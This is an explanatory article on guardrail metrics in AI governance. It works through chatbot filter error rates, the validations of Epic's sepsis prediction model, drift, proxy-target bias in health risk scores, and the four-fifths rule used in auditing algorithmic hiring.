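# Guardrail Metrics for AI Systems: What They Measure and What They Cannot Fix

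## What a guardrail metric is and how one works

A guardrail metric is a number with a limit attached. Someone chooses both before a system goes into use, then monitors the number so they can correct or stop the system if it crosses the limit. For example, a hospital might require its software for spotting a dangerous infection to catch at least eight in ten cases, and a company might require its chatbot to refuse nearly every request for help with a crime. AI governance, the laws, standards and company practices that steer how organisations build and use AI, now relies heavily on these metrics, and some are legally required.

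Engineers also use "guardrail" to mean software that blocks bad messages, such as a filter in front of a chatbot. A guardrail metric only measures things, such as how well that filter works.

### From online experiments to AI

The term comes from A/B tests, in which a company gives a new version of a product to a random group of users and compares them with users of the old one. A team running such a test usually wants to raise one number, and there is nearly always a bad way to do it. For a search engine, judging changes by revenue alone would favour covering the page in ads. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* describes a 2012 test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which longer advertising headlines raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. The result counted as a success because the main measures of user experience did not get significantly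 worse.

Bing sometimes changed a feature to satisfy a guardrail. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) describes a test that added links beneath each ad. Revenue rose, but pages loaded more slowly and measures of user engagement fell, probably because the ads took up more room. Bing then showed fewer ads per search to offset the added space, and the feature still earned tens of millions of dollars a year without leaving users worse off.

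The most exact definition comes from a Spotify paper. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) separates success metrics, which a team wants to improve, from guardrail metrics, which the team does not want to fall by more than a set amount. In its example, a change is meant to increase music listening, and podcast minutes are the guardrail, to guard against music simply replacing podcasts. If δ is the true effect on podcast minutes and m is the tolerated loss, the test starts by assuming that δ ≤ −m, meaning that the change reduces podcast minutes by at least m. The change passes only if the data are strong enough to rule that out.

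Spotify also runs a test that assumes no damage and raises an alarm only when the data show some. A small, noisy experiment will usually fail the guardrail test but pass this one. Passing the second test means only that the experiment found no evidence of harm, which can happen because the organisation collected too little data.

Kohavi and colleagues' chapter *Sample Ratio Mismatch and Other Trust-Related Guardrail Metrics* (2020) distinguishes "organizational" guardrails, which protect the business, from "trust-related" ones, which detect problems with the experiment itself. For example, if an experiment is designed to split users evenly but the two groups clearly differ in size, something has gone wrong in the assignment or the logging, and nobody should trust the other results until the cause is known.

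The practice moved into AI almost unchanged. *How to Evaluate LLMs*, from Microsoft's experimentation team, advises colleagues who add a large language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) to a product to release it gradually and confirm that the product's guardrail metrics hold steady. Companies that sell testing and monitoring tools then broadened the term. Optimizely's *Understanding and implementing guardrail metrics* lists "ethical metrics" for bias, fairness and transparency alongside memory consumption. Future AGI, another vendor, uses the term for "predefined performance and ethical standards" and concedes that such metrics "do not eliminate bias, inaccuracy, or unpredictability". They help people notice these problems, which is less than the word "guardrail" suggests.

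An A/B test compares a new version with the old one while both run on similar users. A hospital or welfare office that adopts an AI system often has no such comparison, so the limit on its guardrail metric has to be an absolute figure, which someone has to justify.

Official guidance gives limited help here. The closest thing to an American template is *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a voluntary risk-management framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising. NIST tells organisations to choose metrics, track them and compare the remaining risk with their own risk tolerance, which they set themselves. NIST staff held three workshops on monitoring AI systems in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers, and they found no trusted standards for the methods. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes one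 participant as saying, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

### The parts of a metric

Suppose a company runs a chatbot behind a filter and wants to know how many harmful messages get through. It sets a rule that the filter may let through at most 5% of harmful messages in any week. This rule has seven parts, several of them unstated.

| Part | In this example |
|---|---|
| Target (what the company wants to know) | How much harm people come to because of messages the filter should have stopped |
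| Proxy (what it records instead) | Messages that reviewers label "harmful" under a written policy |
| Population | All messages that users send in English |
| Formula | Harmful messages let through, divided by all harmful messages |
| Threshold | 5% |
| Time window | One week |
| Person who must act | The safety manager on duty, who can tighten the filter or take the chatbot offline |

The gap between target and proxy is the hardest to see because it doesn't show up in the metric. A message can break the policy without hurting anyone, while a polite question about how a bank verifies its customers can be one step in a fraud. If the policy doesn't cover such questions, reviewers will miss them, and the metric won't reflect the harm.

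The choice of population can also hide problems. In this example, it excludes every language but English. Even within the population, a good average can hide a bad result for one group. NIST therefore suggests disaggregation, which means computing the results separately by race, age, gender or region, according to the privacy organisation EPIC's summary in *Framing the Risk Management Framework*.

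A guardrail's threshold and time window depend on each other, as in Airbnb's system for its own A/B tests. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021), which draws on an account by Airbnb data scientist Tatiana Xifara, reports that a change triggers a review if it lowers an important metric by more than a threshold t. The experiment must also run until the standard error, the typical size of the random error in the estimate, is below a set fraction of t, such as 0.8t. A smaller fraction makes the result more reliable but the experiment longer, which slows the product team. Experiments that reach fewer users can have a larger t so that they finish in about the same time as the rest. The threshold therefore depends partly on how long the company is willing to wait. Airbnb also reviews any statistically significant drop, however small, in a few sensitive metrics such as revenue.

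A metric works as a guardrail only if someone responds when it crosses its limit. Airbnb's guardrails flag about 25 experiments a month. The affected teams review each one, and the company stops about five. Crossing the limit starts a discussion among people who can stop the change, and they usually let it go ahead. NIST similarly recommends that organisations assign responsibility in advance for overriding or switching off an AI system that strays from its intended use. In practice, though, participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe said it was unclear what the plan was once someone detected an anomaly.

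### Four families

The metrics that matter for AI governance fall roughly into four families, according to their target.

- Accuracy metrics concern whether the system gets things right. Example: the share of patients with an infection for whom a hospital's software raises an alert.
- Fairness metrics compare groups. Example: the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate in hiring divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group.
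- Safety metrics concern harm. Example: the share of dangerous requests that a chatbot answers.
- Transparency metrics concern what outsiders can find out. Example: the share of rejected loan applicants who receive the actual reasons for the refusal.

NIST's framework covers the same areas. It calls for organisations to show that a system is valid and reliable, evaluate its fairness and safety, examine risks to transparency and accountability, and explain the model. It has separate entries for security, privacy and environmental impact, so the four families are a convenient but incomplete grouping. NIST also asks organisations to write down the risks they will not or cannot measure, and that list deserves as much attention as the metrics.

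The families of metrics require different information. Accuracy metrics require the right answer, which may take days to learn in medicine and may never be known in hiring, since nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Fairness metrics require records of who belongs to which group, which many organisations do not hold. Safety metrics depend on finding cases that are often rare, and some of the people causing them try to avoid detection. Transparency is the easiest to count, because a document is either public or not, but the count does not show whether anyone can use the documents.

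### Counting errors

Accuracy, fairness and safety metrics mostly use the same simple arithmetic. Suppose the chatbot filter checks 1,000,000 messages in a week, of which 0.1% are harmful. That 0.1% is the base rate, or how common something is in the population being examined. So there are 1,000 harmful messages and 999,000 harmless ones. The filter flags some messages and lets the rest through.

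| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 (true positives) | 50 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 (false positives) | 989,010 (true negatives) | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

"Positive" here means only that the filter flagged the message. Three rates come out of the table:

- Sensitivity is the share of harmful messages that the filter catches: 950 / 1,000 = 95%.
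- The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags: 9,990 / 999,000 = 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are harmful: 950 / 10,940, or about 9%.

The filter misses 5% of harmful messages, so it sits exactly at the company's limit. A 95% catch rate and a 1% false alarm rate sound excellent. Yet more than nine in ten of the messages it flags are innocent. The reason is that harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, and 1% of an enormous number is bigger than 95% of a small one. If b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate, then

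precision = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

If the base rate rises to 1%, the same filter's precision rises to 49%, and at a base rate of 10% it reaches 91%. Precision therefore depends on where a filter is used, and a figure from one setting can be badly misleading in another. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that Uber built for its AI agents, programs that deal with customers and carry out tasks for them. The filter's best configuration had a precision of 96.3% on a test set in which about half the messages should have been blocked. If only one message in a thousand should have been blocked, the same error rates would give a precision under 3%.

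Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, is misleading here. The chatbot filter gets 99.0% of messages right, but a filter that never flagged anything would get 99.9% right.

### Moving the threshold

Most filters of this kind give each message a score, say between 0 and 1, and block any message that scores above a threshold. Lowering it makes the filter stricter. This threshold is part of the filter and is separate from the company's 5% limit on misses. The middle row below is the filter from the example, and the other two rows are invented but follow a typical pattern.

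| Block above | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 999 | 44% |
| 0.7 | 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 3% | 10 | 29,970 | 3% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 catches 40 more harmful messages and blocks 19,980 more harmless ones, about 500 for each extra catch. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the harmful messages contain. Blocking 500 harmless messages may be justified to stop one request for help making a weapon, but it probably isn't to stop one mild insult. If a company publishes only its guardrail's sensitivity, readers can't tell how many harmless messages it blocks.

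Measurements of Uber's filter show the same tradeoff, though the change was to the filter's instructions, not to a score. In its best configuration, the filter uses a list of requests that an agent may handle. When Pal and colleagues added a list of forbidden requests, the share of bad messages that got through fell from 4.7% to 2.0%, but the share of legitimate messages blocked rose from 3.6% to 8.2%. They judged the stricter version worse overall.

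An earlier step in the same work improved the filter itself. With only a general description of the agent, the filter let through 25.0% of bad messages. Adding a list of permitted requests, which the team revised once after studying the filter's mistakes, cut that to 4.7%, while false positives stayed just under 4%. Moving a threshold, by contrast, trades one kind of error for the other, so anyone who reports a drop in misses should also report how false positives changed.

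### Why a block rate is not an error rate

Every figure so far depends on knowing which messages are harmful. A company running a filter doesn't know that, but it does know how many messages it blocked. In the example, the filter blocked 10,940 messages in a million, a block rate of 1.09%.

Block rates are popular because the logs already contain them. Both of the "Responsible AI" metrics that Microsoft recommends for language-model features are block rates: the percentage of users' prompts that a content filter rejects and the percentage of responses that it withholds. These metrics are useful because a sudden jump means that something has changed, and a team can then investigate.

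Block rates do not show whether the filter is right. A filter that caught nothing harmful and blocked 10,940 harmless messages would have the same block rate of 1.09%. Block rates also don't track danger very well. Suppose attackers double the number of harmful messages to 2,000. The filter now flags 1,900 of them, along with 9,980 harmless messages, and the block rate rises from 1.09% to 1.19%, a change few people would notice on a dashboard. The number of harmful messages getting through has doubled, from 50 to 100.

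Pal and colleagues write that Uber uses block rates to help pick out examples to investigate, but that error rates have to come from messages with known labels or from independently judged samples. For live traffic, a more powerful AI model reads each sampled message and a description of what the agent is for, then decides whether the agent should have handled the message, without seeing the filter's decision. Cases where the model and the filter disagree go to independent review before they count in any reported figure. A sample of the cases where they agree is also reviewed, because two models can make the same mistake.

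Teams can estimate a filter's precision much more easily than its miss rate. If reviewers read 1,000 of the blocked messages in the example, they will find about 87 harmful ones and get a decent estimate of precision. If they read 1,000 of the messages that got through, they will most likely find no harmful ones, since there are only 50 misses among 989,060 messages, or about one in every 20,000. Checking the company's 5% limit on misses by random sampling would mean reading hundreds of thousands of messages every week. Teams therefore also test their filters on messages whose labels they already know. Uber, for example, uses a curated set of clear-cut cases and another of known attacks. These tests give a firm count of misses, but only for the kinds of attack included in them.

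## Accuracy: two risk scores in American hospitals

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, leads to an estimated 1.7 million adult hospitalisations a year in the United States. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each extra hour before treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. The early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, have many other causes, so hospitals run software that searches patients' electronic records for cases that staff might miss. Dutta and colleagues call one such program, the Epic Sepsis Model, "perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care". Its published accuracy figures range from little better than chance to excellent, and much of that variation comes from how and when researchers measured accuracy.

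### From a score to an alert

Epic Systems, whose record software runs in more than half of American hospitals, released the model in 2018. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed it using data from more than 400,000 hospital stays and emergency visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. This first version was a logistic regression, a formula that gives each item in the record a fixed weight and adds up the results.

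The software recalculates every patient's score about every 15 minutes. Each health system picks a threshold, and when a patient's score reaches it, an alert prompts a nurse or doctor to consider sepsis. The alert helps only if it arrives before the staff have recognized the problem and if they still pay attention to alerts.

Researchers usually evaluate such a score by its AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without sepsis. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 8 and 4, and three patients without it score 6, 3 and 1. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of the six possible pairings, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.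 Random scores would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking would get 1.

AUROC requires no threshold and doesn't depend on the base rate. This makes it useful for comparing models, but it gives ward staff little idea of how many false alarms to expect.

Calibration is a separate property that describes how closely stated risks match observed rates. If the software gives 100 patients a 10% risk, about 10 of them should develop sepsis. Halving everyone's stated risk would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged. Epic's current version produces scores from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Dutta and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, compared them with what happened to patients, and found an average gap of 0.05. That gap is large given that only 2.9% of the encounters involved sepsis.

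### The 2021 validation

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. By then, hundreds of hospitals already had that version. The study counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. The following table is calculated from its published totals.

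| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of hospitalisations and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. The chance of sepsis was about 7% for patients in general, 12% for those with an alert (the model's precision) and 5% for those without one, so an alert gave staff rather little information. The AUROC was 0.63, and calibration was also poor.

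Doctors had already begun to treat most of the 843 cases it caught, so that number overstates the score's usefulness. An alert might have helped only the 183 of these patients who did not get antibiotics in time. That is one patient for every 38 flagged hospitalisations.

Epic had reported substantially better performance. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher on the study attributed the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic's analysis was not wrong, the researcher said, but it relied on billing codes alone, which the researcher considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The Michigan team used public-health surveillance criteria, and accepted diagnostic codes only alongside signs of inflammation and organ failure. A hospital that read Epic's figure as the chance of catching sepsis at the bedside would have been misled.

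### Following the doctors

A later Michigan study examined whether the score was detecting sepsis or doctors' suspicion of it. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and often starts antibiotics, and both orders go into the record that the software uses. The original model included antibiotics as a predictor.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test of the model's scores for 77,000 adult inpatients, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. When the researchers used scores from the entire stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. That fell to 62%, close to the 2021 result, when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

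These three AUROCs are for one model at one hospital. The 87% accurately describes how well the scores separate the two groups and would look fine on a dashboard, but it includes predictions that came too late to give anyone new information. The definition of a metric for an early-warning system should include the time window.

### The revised model

These results are for the first version of Epic's model. Epic released a second version in 2022, which combines many small decision trees instead of using fixed weights, and which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

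*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned it locally. The study also computed the old version's scores in the background, so both models were compared on the same patients. The new one did better at every site and every threshold. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, agreed with what outside researchers found.

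To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Score needed | Precision | Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 | 10% |
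| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 | 20% |

A threshold that suits one hospital can be badly wrong for another. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, possibly far fewer. MetroHealth has the best AUROC in the table but lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis is much rarer among MetroHealth's patients.

The researchers followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, since those scores are unreliable. This excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model's sensitivity there falls from 60% to about 42%.

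The new version depends much less on doctors' suspicion, though some dependence remains, at least in Massachusetts. When Wong, Currey and colleagues moved the cutoff earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (another common sign that a doctor suspects sepsis), the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues, who ran the model silently on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts, also saw no drop for the standard research definition of sepsis when they kept only scores from before culture or antibiotic orders. But keeping only scores from before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75.

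The Massachusetts team also evaluated the same scores against three official definitions of sepsis: the research standard, Medicare's quality measure and a public-health surveillance definition. Depending on the definition, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. A hospital could therefore change its AUROC by about 0.09 by switching definitions, without changing the model.

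Which patients are included matters at least as much. About 68% of the Massachusetts encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and most of those patients are easy to rank below someone with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who are the ones ward staff have to tell apart.

### Counting patients or counting alerts

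Most of these figures count each hospital stay as one prediction, but staff receive many predictions during a stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this difference using 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals.

The researchers first evaluated the score the usual way. For a patient with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset; for anyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86. At a threshold of 25, which Epic suggests as a starting point, there were six false alerts for each true one. Then they went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score of the previous two hours, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and the false alerts rose to 24 for each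 true one.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method overstates the model's accuracy. It discards false alarms that patients with sepsis set off earlier in their stay. Patients without sepsis also have little time to trigger an alert, because they leave after a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues' own figure may be low, though, because they tested the general version of the model without local training. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained version with the same eight-hour horizon and got 0.84 from individual predictions.

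The alert burden is heavy everywhere, whichever AUROC is more accurate. Hospitals commonly respond by muting further alerts on a patient for several hours after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts but left precision low. In Boston, it also lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because many patients who later develop sepsis set off a false alarm early on, and the mute then hides the later, correct alert. A limit on alerts per nurse per shift would therefore be a risky guardrail unless it were paired with a limit on missed cases.

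### Drift, and the spring of 2020

A model that works at launch may not keep working. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. The model flagged 9% of patients on an average day three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, and 21% three weeks after it. Part of that rise came from a drop in patient numbers. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and the number of inpatients had fallen by 35%, which left a sicker group behind. If the absent patients had produced no alerts, their absence would have lifted the share to about 14%. But the number of alerts also rose by 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363, which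 the drop in patient numbers cannot explain.

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, blame dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to build a model and the data it is used on. Before the pandemic, a fever in a hospital patient was fairly good evidence of bacterial sepsis. In April 2020 it often meant COVID-19, and they describe the resulting alerts as "spurious". One of the letter's authors chaired the committee that switched the model off.

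The alert counts can't confirm that diagnosis, though it is plausible. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and an alert count, like a chatbot filter's block rate, doesn't measure how often the system is wrong. They add that the pause could have been sensible even if the alerts were accurate, because hospitals had designed their response to alerts around bacterial infections. Michigan later turned the alerts back on, and the original model triggered them until the hospital switched to the new version in November 2024.

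Engineers distinguish two kinds of drift, both defined in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 papers and articles (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025). Data drift is a change in the inputs, such as more patients with fevers. Concept drift is a change in what the inputs imply, such as a fever no longer pointing to the same disease. A monitor can detect data drift within days by comparing this week's inputs or scores with those from the training period. Concept drift can occur while the inputs look normal, and detecting it directly requires data on outcomes.

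Finlayson and colleagues list causes more ordinary than a pandemic: a switch to new diagnostic codes, a more sensitive blood test, a merger that brings in rural patients, and a software update that redefines a variable without notice. They want governance committees to watch for such changes, and they want doctors and nurses to have an easy way to report alerts that make no sense. At Michigan, nurses' reports led to the pause.

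Where outcomes are available, the simplest check is to recompute accuracy at regular intervals. Dutta and colleagues did this weekly for almost six months in 2024 and found no drift. *SMART* (2026), a template for documenting clinical AI, includes an example plan in which staff review calibration and AUROC every quarter, and revalidate the model if the AUROC drops below 0.72 or the prevalence of the condition shifts by more than 10%. An AUROC limit like that would have caught Epic's first version at Michigan, if someone there had computed the AUROC. But most clinical AI tools in use never undergo systematic re-evaluation, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026).

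### When treatment changes the answer

Outcomes are difficult to use partly because they arrive late. A hospital can't be sure that a patient avoided sepsis until the patient goes home, and billing codes come even later. Naveed and colleagues note that monitoring teams therefore use drift in the inputs and predictions as a proxy for accuracy.

A worse problem is that a useful model changes the outcomes that people later use to grade it. Its scores fall as doctors prevent more of the bad outcomes it predicts. Suppose a model flags 100 patients out of 1,000. Without treatment, 40 of those 100 would deteriorate, as would 10 of the other 900. The model's precision is 40% and its sensitivity 80%. Now suppose doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 20 of the 40 deteriorations. The records will then contain 20 bad outcomes among the flagged patients and 10 among the rest, so measured precision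 falls to 20% and measured sensitivity to 67%.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When the chance that a patient received treatment rose by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was off by about 40% and precision by about 65%, even though the model had not changed. A hospital that trusted these figures might stop using a tool that was saving lives.

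Their remedy is to estimate how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented and add them back:

true precision = observed precision + (share of all patients saved by alerts) / (share of all patients flagged).

In the example, that is 20% + 2% / 10% = 40%, which is correct. Nobody observes the 2%, and estimating it takes a good causal model of what the treatment does. The estimate also depends on the untestable assumption that no unrecorded factor affects both who gets treated and who deteriorates. The method works only for models that make one prediction per patient, so it can't be used on a sepsis score that updates every 15 minutes. A hospital could instead withhold alerts from a random group of patients and grade the model on them. This would keep the alerts from distorting the figures, but it becomes hard to defend ethically once staff rely on the alerts.

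With sepsis, alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Under the research definition, a patient has sepsis only if someone orders a culture and gives antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, and the patient then counts as a correctly predicted case. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, but they note that sepsis rates stayed at their historical level after the switch and that staff at all four systems had already been receiving alerts from the old model. The Boston and Massachusetts studies avoided the problem because staff never saw the scores, but a hospital can withhold the scores only before it starts using a model, or by giving up the model's benefits for a while.

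### TREWS and the speed of response

All these metrics measure how accurate predictions are, not whether patients live longer. The best-known evidence on survival concerns a different product, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed and a company called Bayesian Health sells. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, a news report from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes a 2022 study of more than 764,000 patient encounters at five hospitals. Sepsis patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the system's alerts, which means 18 fewer deaths for every 100 that would otherwise have occurred.

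The study was observational. It compared patients whose clinicians responded promptly with patients whose clinicians did not, without assigning the responses at random. A well-staffed ward may answer alerts faster and also give better care in other ways. Doctors may respond soonest when an alert matches what they already see, which would make the fast group the clear-cut, treatable cases. Or they may respond soonest to the sickest patients, in which case the true benefit is larger than 18%. Researchers can adjust only for differences that appear in the records.

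The study shows that prompt responses to alerts were associated with survival across a very large number of patients. It can't show how many of those patients would have died without TREWS, because every patient in the comparison had it. Measuring that would take a trial in which only some wards or patients get alerts. Still, the result gives hospitals a reason to track how many alerts get a response and how quickly, which AUROC doesn't measure.

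The Food and Drug Administration cleared the system on 30 April 2026 as "substantially equivalent", meaning comparable to a device already on the market (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026). The agency did not rule on whether the system reduces deaths.

### A good prediction of the wrong thing

Health systems also use risk scores to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give extra help to people with complex illnesses. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes a 2019 study in *Science* in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one widely used commercial score. The programme was meant for patients with the greatest medical need, but the score predicted how much a patient's care would cost. Cost data are easy to obtain, and caring for sick people does tend to cost more.

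Obermeyer's team found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients to whom the algorithm had given the same score. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so a Black patient had to be more ill to reach the same predicted cost. With a target closer to medical need, the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. The developer then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which sharply reduced the gap in illness at a given score.

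None of the accuracy metrics described so far would have exposed this, because the model, as Ragnedda and Ruiu put it, "was competently predicting the wrong thing". A health system might spend $10,000 a year on one patient and $7,000 on another who is equally ill but has trouble getting appointments. A score that predicts both amounts exactly has perfect ranking and perfect calibration, but it gives the patient with better access to care higher priority for extra care.

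Epic's first model had the opposite fault. It predicted the right thing, sepsis, but did so badly. A hospital could find that out by checking scores against its own patients' outcomes, and better modelling then fixed much of the problem. For the cost score, more data and better modelling would only have improved its predictions of cost. To find its fault, someone had to use a measure the developer had not, illness, and compare it across groups with the same score. Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit to name the proxies in a system and explain why they represent the underlying goal. That would at least have documented the choice of cost so that someone could question it.

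Measures of need are also flawed. Medical records contain only the illnesses doctors have diagnosed, so a patient who rarely sees a doctor looks healthier than they are. A target built from diagnoses is closer to need than spending is, but, like spending, it can understate the needs of patients who get less care.

The sepsis studies have this problem too. The research definition requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated counts as not having it. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked the revised model by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found that it did not do notably worse for any group than that group's sepsis rate would suggest. But if doctors at those hospitals overlooked sepsis more often in one group, the overlooked patients would be missing from the count of cases, and low scores for them would count as correct.

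## Fairness in hiring: the four-fifths rule and New York City's audit law

Employers never learn how rejected applicants would have done the job, so fairness metrics in hiring mostly compare the selection rates of different groups instead of measuring whether each decision was right. American employers have used one such comparison, the four-fifths rule, since the 1970s, and it now applies to software too. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms. Many of these employers buy their algorithms from the same few vendors.

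### Selection rates and the 0.8 limit

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass a given stage of hiring, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under federal guidelines from 1978, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral procedure gives one race, sex or ethnic group substantially worse results. Lawyers also call this disparate impact, as distinct from disparate treatment, in which an employer treats people differently because of their race or sex.

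The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces much of federal workplace discrimination law, has called the four-fifths threshold "merely a rule of thumb" (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025). A ratio below 0.8 can lead to an investigation, but it doesn't settle whether the employer broke the law.

With few applicants, the ratio swings a good deal by chance, so the usual practice is to add a test of statistical significance. Let s₁ and n₁ be the selection rate and number of applicants for the most-selected group, s₂ and n₂ the same figures for the group of interest, and p the selection rate for the two groups combined. Then

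z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

If the two groups had equal chances, the gap between them would push z above 1.96 or below −1.96 less than 5% of the time. Bommasani and colleagues count adverse impact only when the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. Three invented cases show how each condition affects the result.

| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z | Adverse impact? |
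|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% and 38% | 0.76 | 1.7 | No, could easily be chance |
| 1,000 | 50% and 38% | 0.76 | 5.4 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 50% and 48% | 0.96 | 2.8 | No, real but small |

An employer with few applicants can therefore have a low ratio without failing the combined test. The ratio also depends on whether one counts selections or rejections. If an employer advances 98% of one group and 90% of another, the impact ratio is 0.92, well above the 0.8 threshold, but the second group is rejected five times as often.

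### From games to recommendations

The vendor pymetrics built the four-fifths rule into its product. Job applicants play 12 or 16 short online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company turned the results into recommendations.

The employer first picks 50 to 100 current staff who do the job well, and they play the games. pymetrics then trains a model to distinguish their play from that of a comparison sample drawn from its database of past players. The model scores each new applicant, and the employer sees a label such as "recommended" or "not recommended". The employer wants to know how well the applicant would do the job, but the model estimates how closely the applicant plays like people the employer already rates highly, who may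 be an unrepresentative group.

To guard against that, pymetrics tested each model before release on a separate set of past players who had volunteered their race and sex. The set typically had more than 10,000 people, with equal numbers from each protected group. Data scientists searched for a combination of game measurements that predicted well and kept the impact ratio of the lowest-scoring group at 0.8 or above. The model had to pass with the cutoff at the 50th percentile of scores and again at the 70th, because a stricter cutoff can produce a different ratio. If no model passed, the company's policy was not to release one, which made the impact ratio a guardrail metric in the full sense.

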